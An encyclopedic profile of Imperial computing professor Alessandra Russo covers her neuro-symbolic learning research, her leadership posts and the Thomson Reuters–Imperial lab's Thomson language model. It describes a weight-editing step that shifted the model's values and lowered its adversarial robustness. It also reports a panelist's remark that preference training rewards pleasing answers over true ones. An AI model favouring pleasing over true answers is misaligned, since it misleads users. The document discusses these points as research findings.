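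4. The rule learner uses the new weights to keep or replace the rule, and the cycle starts again.

In one experiment, NSIL trained on 3,000 sequences of two to five handwritten digits, each labelled only with the sum of its digits. It learned the correct rule for addition and read 98.4% of single digits correctly, compared with 95.3% for Meta_Abd, the closest earlier system. On sequences of 100 digits, whose totals are typically around 450, its answers were off by 3.96 on average, compared with 6.59 for Meta_Abd. The learned rule is exact, so NSIL's errors come from misread digits.

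Another experiment used ILASP's expressiveness. The task was to decide whether it was possible to choose at most two numbers so that every group in a given list contained at least one of them. For the groups {1}, {1, 3} and {4}, the numbers 1 and 4 are enough, but for {1}, {2, 3} and {4}, no two numbers are enough. The training examples were labelled only yes or no, but the learned program could list all the solutions because each one was an answer set.

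NSIL's accuracy depends more on the amount of data than FFNSL's does. When both learned to add two digits from 24,000 pairs of images, they were about equally accurate, at 97.6% and 97.5%. With 5% of the pairs, NSIL fell to 87.8% but FFNSL fell only to 91.5%, because FFNSL's network had already learned from labelled digits. A large rule space also slows NSIL. In another arithmetic task, allowing more operations in the rules increased its running time from 8 minutes to 16 hours, even with FastLAS as the rule learner, although it still found the right rule.

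### Reward machines and brain scans

The group has also applied rule learning to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The reward may depend on what the agent did earlier, for example if it must visit several places before reaching a goal. A reward machine tracks the agent's progress by dividing the task into stages and giving the conditions for moving from one to the next.

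Earlier reward machines had to name every place separately, so "visit both yellow checkpoints" needed one path for each order in which the agent might reach them. The number of paths grew quickly with the number of checkpoints. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) allows conditions with "all" and "any", so "all yellow checkpoints" is a single condition however many there are. ILASP learns these reward machines from records of the agent's attempts.

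In the hardest of the three tasks, the agent had to visit any blue checkpoint, all the yellow ones and checkpoint 7, and then reach the goal. FORM learned the correct machine, while an earlier method that Russo also co-developed ran out of time. On a task where both kinds of machine had the same number of stages, the two methods did about equally well. Reusing a machine learned with two yellow checkpoints also sped up learning with four or six. All these tests used a small simulated grid.

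*LearnAD* (2025) applies FastLAS to Alzheimer's disease. Thomas Andrews, a SPIKE doctoral student, wrote it with Russo, Law and Sara Ahmadi-Abhari of Imperial's School of Public Health. They used brain scans of 304 people, half of whom had the disease, to measure the strength of connections between 84 regions of the brain. In the best version, a decision tree picks out the three most informative connections, and FastLAS learns rules about their strength. The table compares LearnAD with standard methods and counts the individual statements in each model to measure how hard it is to read.

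| Method | Accuracy | Statements in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.9% | 797 |
| Graph neural network | 68.9% | not applicable |
| Support vector machine | 66.4% | not applicable |
| LearnAD | 65.7% | 23 |
| Decision tree, selected connections only | 63.9% | not reported |
| Decision tree, all connections | 58.6% | 251 |

Guessing would be right half the time, so none of these methods is close to being a diagnostic test. Selecting the connections first accounts for 5.3 of the 7.1 percentage points by which LearnAD beats the ordinary decision tree, so FastLAS contributes less than the full lead suggests. LearnAD's clearer advantage is that its rule set is short enough for a doctor to read in full and compare with what is known about the disease. In every run, the rules included the connection between the left temporal pole and the left hippocampus, a region that is important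 for forming memories and shrinks in people with Alzheimer's.

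## Leadership roles and present position

As of late 2026, Russo has three leadership posts besides her chair and the SPIKE group. She co-directs a doctoral training centre in safe and trusted AI, convenes Imperial's cross-disciplinary work on human and artificial intelligence, and directs a research lab that Imperial runs with Thomson Reuters, a company that sells legal, tax and news information. She is no longer Head of the Department of Computing.

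### The headship and its end

According to Imperial College London's notice, Russo accepted the headship for one year from 1 July 2024. She succeeded Michael Huth, who was leaving for a senior post at a German university. A second Imperial notice lists Stefanos Zafeiriou, a professor of machine learning and computer vision, as the next head for five years from 1 September 2025. Neither notice covers July and August 2025. Russo may have stayed on for those two months, but this is a guess.

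Some later pages still call her head, including the biography on her staff profile, as of July 2026, and a picture caption in a press release by Thomson Reuters (2025), dated 2 December. The notices are better evidence because they give exact terms, whereas old biographies often stay online unrevised. Her profile also has a list of current positions, which contains only the professorship. Imperial College London's *Professor Stefanos Zafeiriou*, the staff profile of her successor, lists him as head.

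### Doctoral training in safe and trusted AI

King's College London leads the UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI (STAI CDT), with Imperial as its partner. UKRI is the national research funder. The centre's *Training the next generation of experts* defines an AI system as safe if there is some assurance that it behaves correctly, and as trustworthy if the average user can have "well-placed confidence" in it. The word "well-placed" matters because users may trust a fluent system that is often wrong.

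The centre concentrates on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge in an explicit language, as logic programs do. Like Russo's own research, it aims for systems that people can read and check. Some students work on topics further from symbolic AI. STAI CDT's news pages describe projects on testing code written by language models and on farm workers' views of fruit-picking robots. The centre's first graduate, Patrick Henriksen, wrote a thesis on verifying and repairing neural networks.

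King's College London's *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019) set out a plan for five yearly intakes totalling about 65 students, starting in September 2019. Twenty students joined in the fifth intake in 2023 and should finish their four-year PhDs in about 2027. The centre was still holding events in the spring and summer of 2026, and King's now has its own doctoral programme that builds on the centre. Russo's biography on the centre's website gives no start date for her co-directorship.

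### The School of Convergence Science

In November 2024 Imperial announced four Schools of Convergence Science and their first co-directors, including Russo. "Convergence science" is Imperial's term for research that starts from a large practical problem and combines whatever disciplines it needs. According to NIHR Imperial BRC's *Imperial Schools of Convergence Science announces academic leaders*, each school would have four co-directors, who would take turns as convener, the school's point of contact.

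The plan later changed to a single School with four themes, which launched in June 2025. Imperial College London's *Our leadership structure* lists Russo as convening co-director of the Human and Artificial Intelligence theme. Anthony Bull, a biomedical engineer, directs and manages the whole School, so Russo's role is mainly academic leadership within the theme.

*Building the future of AI*, a 2026 Imperial College London magazine article, names three other co-directors: Payam Barnaghi, who applies AI to medicine; Aldo Faisal, who works on AI and neuroscience; and the physicist Will Branford. Their theme's long-term goals for the 2030s are hardware as efficient as biological intelligence and robots that can act safely alongside people in changing surroundings. It also aims for a model that can reason and design new solutions by 2035, and machines that understand emotions in the 2040s. Russo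 told the magazine that she wanted AI "that augments us, is trustworthy and serves everyone".

According to her staff profile, she is also the promoter of "Intelligible AI", another multidisciplinary initiative at Imperial, and has been principal or co-investigator on more than 25 funded research projects worth over £15 million in total.

### The Frontier AI Research Lab

Russo directs the Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab, the School's first strategic partnership. The partners announced the five-year collaboration on 2 December 2025 and formally launched it on 18 May 2026. The associate directors are Felix Steffek, a law professor at Cambridge, and Jonathan Richard Schwarz, head of AI research at Thomson Reuters and a visiting professor at Imperial.

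In *Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London announce new Frontier AI Lab*, Ntumba describes plans for research on autonomous AI systems, reasoning, safety, and AI's effects on jobs and access to justice. The lab also planned to train large models jointly with Thomson Reuters, which few universities can afford. Imperial contributes its computing cluster, and Thomson Reuters gives researchers access to its legal and news content. The announcement promises "guaranteed multi-year funding" but gives no amount.

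The Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab also promises places for more than a dozen PhD students. In June 2026, a month after the launch and with recruitment still under way, its *People* page listed one, Shengzhuang Chen, and two senior researchers, Andrew Bean and Nabeel Seedat. The Department of Computing hosts the lab, whose team works at Imperial's White City campus. The latest event on the lab's calendar was a day of talks there on AI safety and sovereignty, scheduled for 18 November 2026.

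### The Thomson model

The lab's first large result was its contribution to Thomson, a language model that Thomson Reuters launched on 24 August 2026. The company presents it as an example of "sovereign AI", which an organisation can build, run and control itself. According to Thomson Reuters (2026), the model's first use is to review large sets of documents in CoCounsel Legal, the company's software for lawyers. The company owns the main model and has released the weights of a smaller version for academic and non-commercial use.

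Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) built the model described in *Thomson* from Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone can download Qwen's weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. The project cost about $40 million, including staff, computing and payments to experts. Most of that went on research and infrastructure that the company can reuse, and the final training run cost less than $450,000. Imperial's news coverage compares the $40 million with the billions spent on leading models, but that figure excludes what Alibaba had already spent on Qwen.

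The main technical problem was catastrophic forgetting. A network uses the same weights for many tasks, so training it on legal documents can damage its ability to do mathematics or follow instructions. The training material contained 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words). About a third were company documents, a third were rewritten versions of those documents, and a third were general text included to help preserve the model's existing abilities.

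Chen and colleagues tried gentler training, with smaller adjustments or less text. The model forgot less, but it also learned less. After the later stages of training, none of the gently trained models did better than one that had never been trained on the new documents.

They had more success by training the model hard and then blending it with its earlier self. For every weight $w$, the blended value is

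$$w_{\text{blend}} = (1-\alpha)\,w_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,w_{\text{new}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share that comes from the newly trained model. For example, if a weight was 0.50 before training and 0.90 after it, and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the blended weight is 0.62. Chen and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1, in combination with different amounts and intensities of training. Intensive training with a small $\alpha$ beat gentle training on both specialist and general tasks. This is surprising, because a small share of a large change sounds much like a small change. Evidently the longer training moved the weights in a more useful direction, and blending then kept most of the old abilities.

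After the blend, two more stages taught the model to prefer better answers and to do research with search tools. The table compares the finished model with the version of Qwen it started from.

| Test scores (%) | Qwen | Thomson |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 73.0 | 78.5 |
| General abilities | 73.5 | 76.7 |
| Legal work | 73.3 | 78.4 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 |

Thomson therefore lost some coding ability, but its general abilities improved on average. The best model in the comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 79.5. The comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is less reliable because Thomson Reuters had tested that model without its reasoning mode, according to LawSites' *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026). Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer, replied that the reasoning tests had not finished in time and that he expected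 them to raise the score, but "not dramatically".

In a separate blind study, experts rated more than 3,000 conversations and preferred Thomson overall to each of five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. However, Thomson could search licensed legal databases and Reuters news, while the other systems could search the open web. Thomson was clearly ahead on legal questions, but results on general questions were mixed, so much of its advantage may come from the databases.

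### What Imperial contributed

Imperial's clearest contribution is the stage that changed Qwen's values before the model learned anything new. Qwen's answers on contested political and historical topics reflected its original training, and the aim was to bring them into line with the Public AI Constitution, an openly published statement of how a model should behave, based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Chen and colleagues describe the procedure.

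1. The researchers wrote two sets of prompts on the same range of topics. One set triggered the unwanted behaviour and the other did not.
2. They recorded the network's internal activity just before it began each answer, and averaged it for each set. The difference between the two averages gave a direction, $v$, associated with the behaviour.
3. They edited the weights so that the network produced less activity in that direction. If $W$ is a table of weights and $\Delta W$ is the edit, the requirement is

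$$v^{\top}(W+\Delta W) = (1-\lambda)\,v^{\top}W$$

where $\lambda$ is the fraction to remove. Many different edits satisfy this equation. The researchers chose the one that, by their estimate, would disturb the model's other answers least.

4. They trained the model on pairs of answers, to prefer the one that followed the constitution.

The result was an intermediate model, Snowdon. It scored about 75 points higher than Qwen on a 100-point test of contested geopolitical topics, while its general ability changed by no more than a point. It refused 0.8 percentage points fewer unsafe requests, which suggests the edit did little harm to safety.

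The same report has less reassuring results from adversarial tests, which try to provoke bad behaviour. The large version of Qwen scored 95.9% and the large Snowdon 78.8%. The model's reasoning mode was off for the refusal test and on for the adversarial one, which may explain part of the gap. Later training brought the score back up to 93.4% in Thomson, the finished model, so little was lost in the end, but Snowdon by itself is less robust than Qwen.

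Credit for the blending is harder to assign. Chen and colleagues mark their chapter on it as co-written by DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data. Silverman, in *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*, credits a team from the lab, led by Schwarz, with testing the ways to prevent forgetting. Both accounts may be right, since the partners shared the work. The lab's list of publications also includes CapTrack, the set of tests the team used to monitor forgetting throughout training.

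The people also don't divide neatly between the company and the university. Chen, Bean and Seedat, the only research staff listed on the lab's June page, are three of the report's five primary authors, and Schwarz led the project. But the report lists Thomson Reuters email addresses for its authors, with an Imperial address for Schwarz.

Russo is not among the 26 authors, and the Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab's *Publications* list does not name her as an author of any other work. The list credits the paper on changing the model's values to Imperial College London as a whole, without naming individual authors. On this evidence, she led the institution that contributed to Thomson, but there is no sign that she designed the model.

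Thomson is also very different from the systems she has built. Nobody can read its billions of weights as they could read a set of rules from ILASP. Her profile connects the two by listing "provable guarantees over the performance of frontier AI" among the aims of her neuro-symbolic research, but the value-changing procedure relies on measured results and offers no such guarantee.

### Public statements on AI

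Russo's fullest recent public remarks on AI and society come from the lab's launch. Langley (2026), in *Imperial and Thomson Reuters mark launch of five-year Frontier AI partnership*, reports three questions that she said the lab could help answer. The first was how to build AI systems that are "reliably truthful" as well as capable. The second was how to share productivity gains across regions, professions and communities, rather than leave them to a few people, and how to make those gains reflect the values of society and democracy. The third was how people can keep meaningful oversight of systems that increasingly act on their own.

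She left the answers to the panel that followed. On truthfulness, Lucia Specia, an Imperial professor of natural language processing, said that developers train models on human preferences, which rewards answers people like over true ones. Schwarz replied that developers should teach models to withhold answers that are likely to be unreliable.

Russo closed the discussion by calling for AI that is trustworthy, equitable and accountable, and for "not just technically aligned AI, but democratically legitimate AI". Technical alignment usually means that a system does what its developers intend. She was presumably contrasting legitimate AI with a system that follows its developers' intentions when the public had no say in them. She did not say what would make a system legitimate, and her remark does not commit her to any particular law or form of regulation.

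She had sounded more optimistic when the partners announced the lab in December 2025, saying that AI could strengthen society, revive traditional industries and create new kinds of work.

In August 2026, commenting on Thomson, she said that "we need more than ever-larger models and ever-greater computing power" to benefit from AI. Developers also need deep knowledge of the field where people will use a system and of the conditions there. Thomson supports this up to a point, because specialist documents and expert advice improved it at a modest cost. But it started from a model with 397 billion weights, so it also depended on Alibaba's earlier large-scale training.
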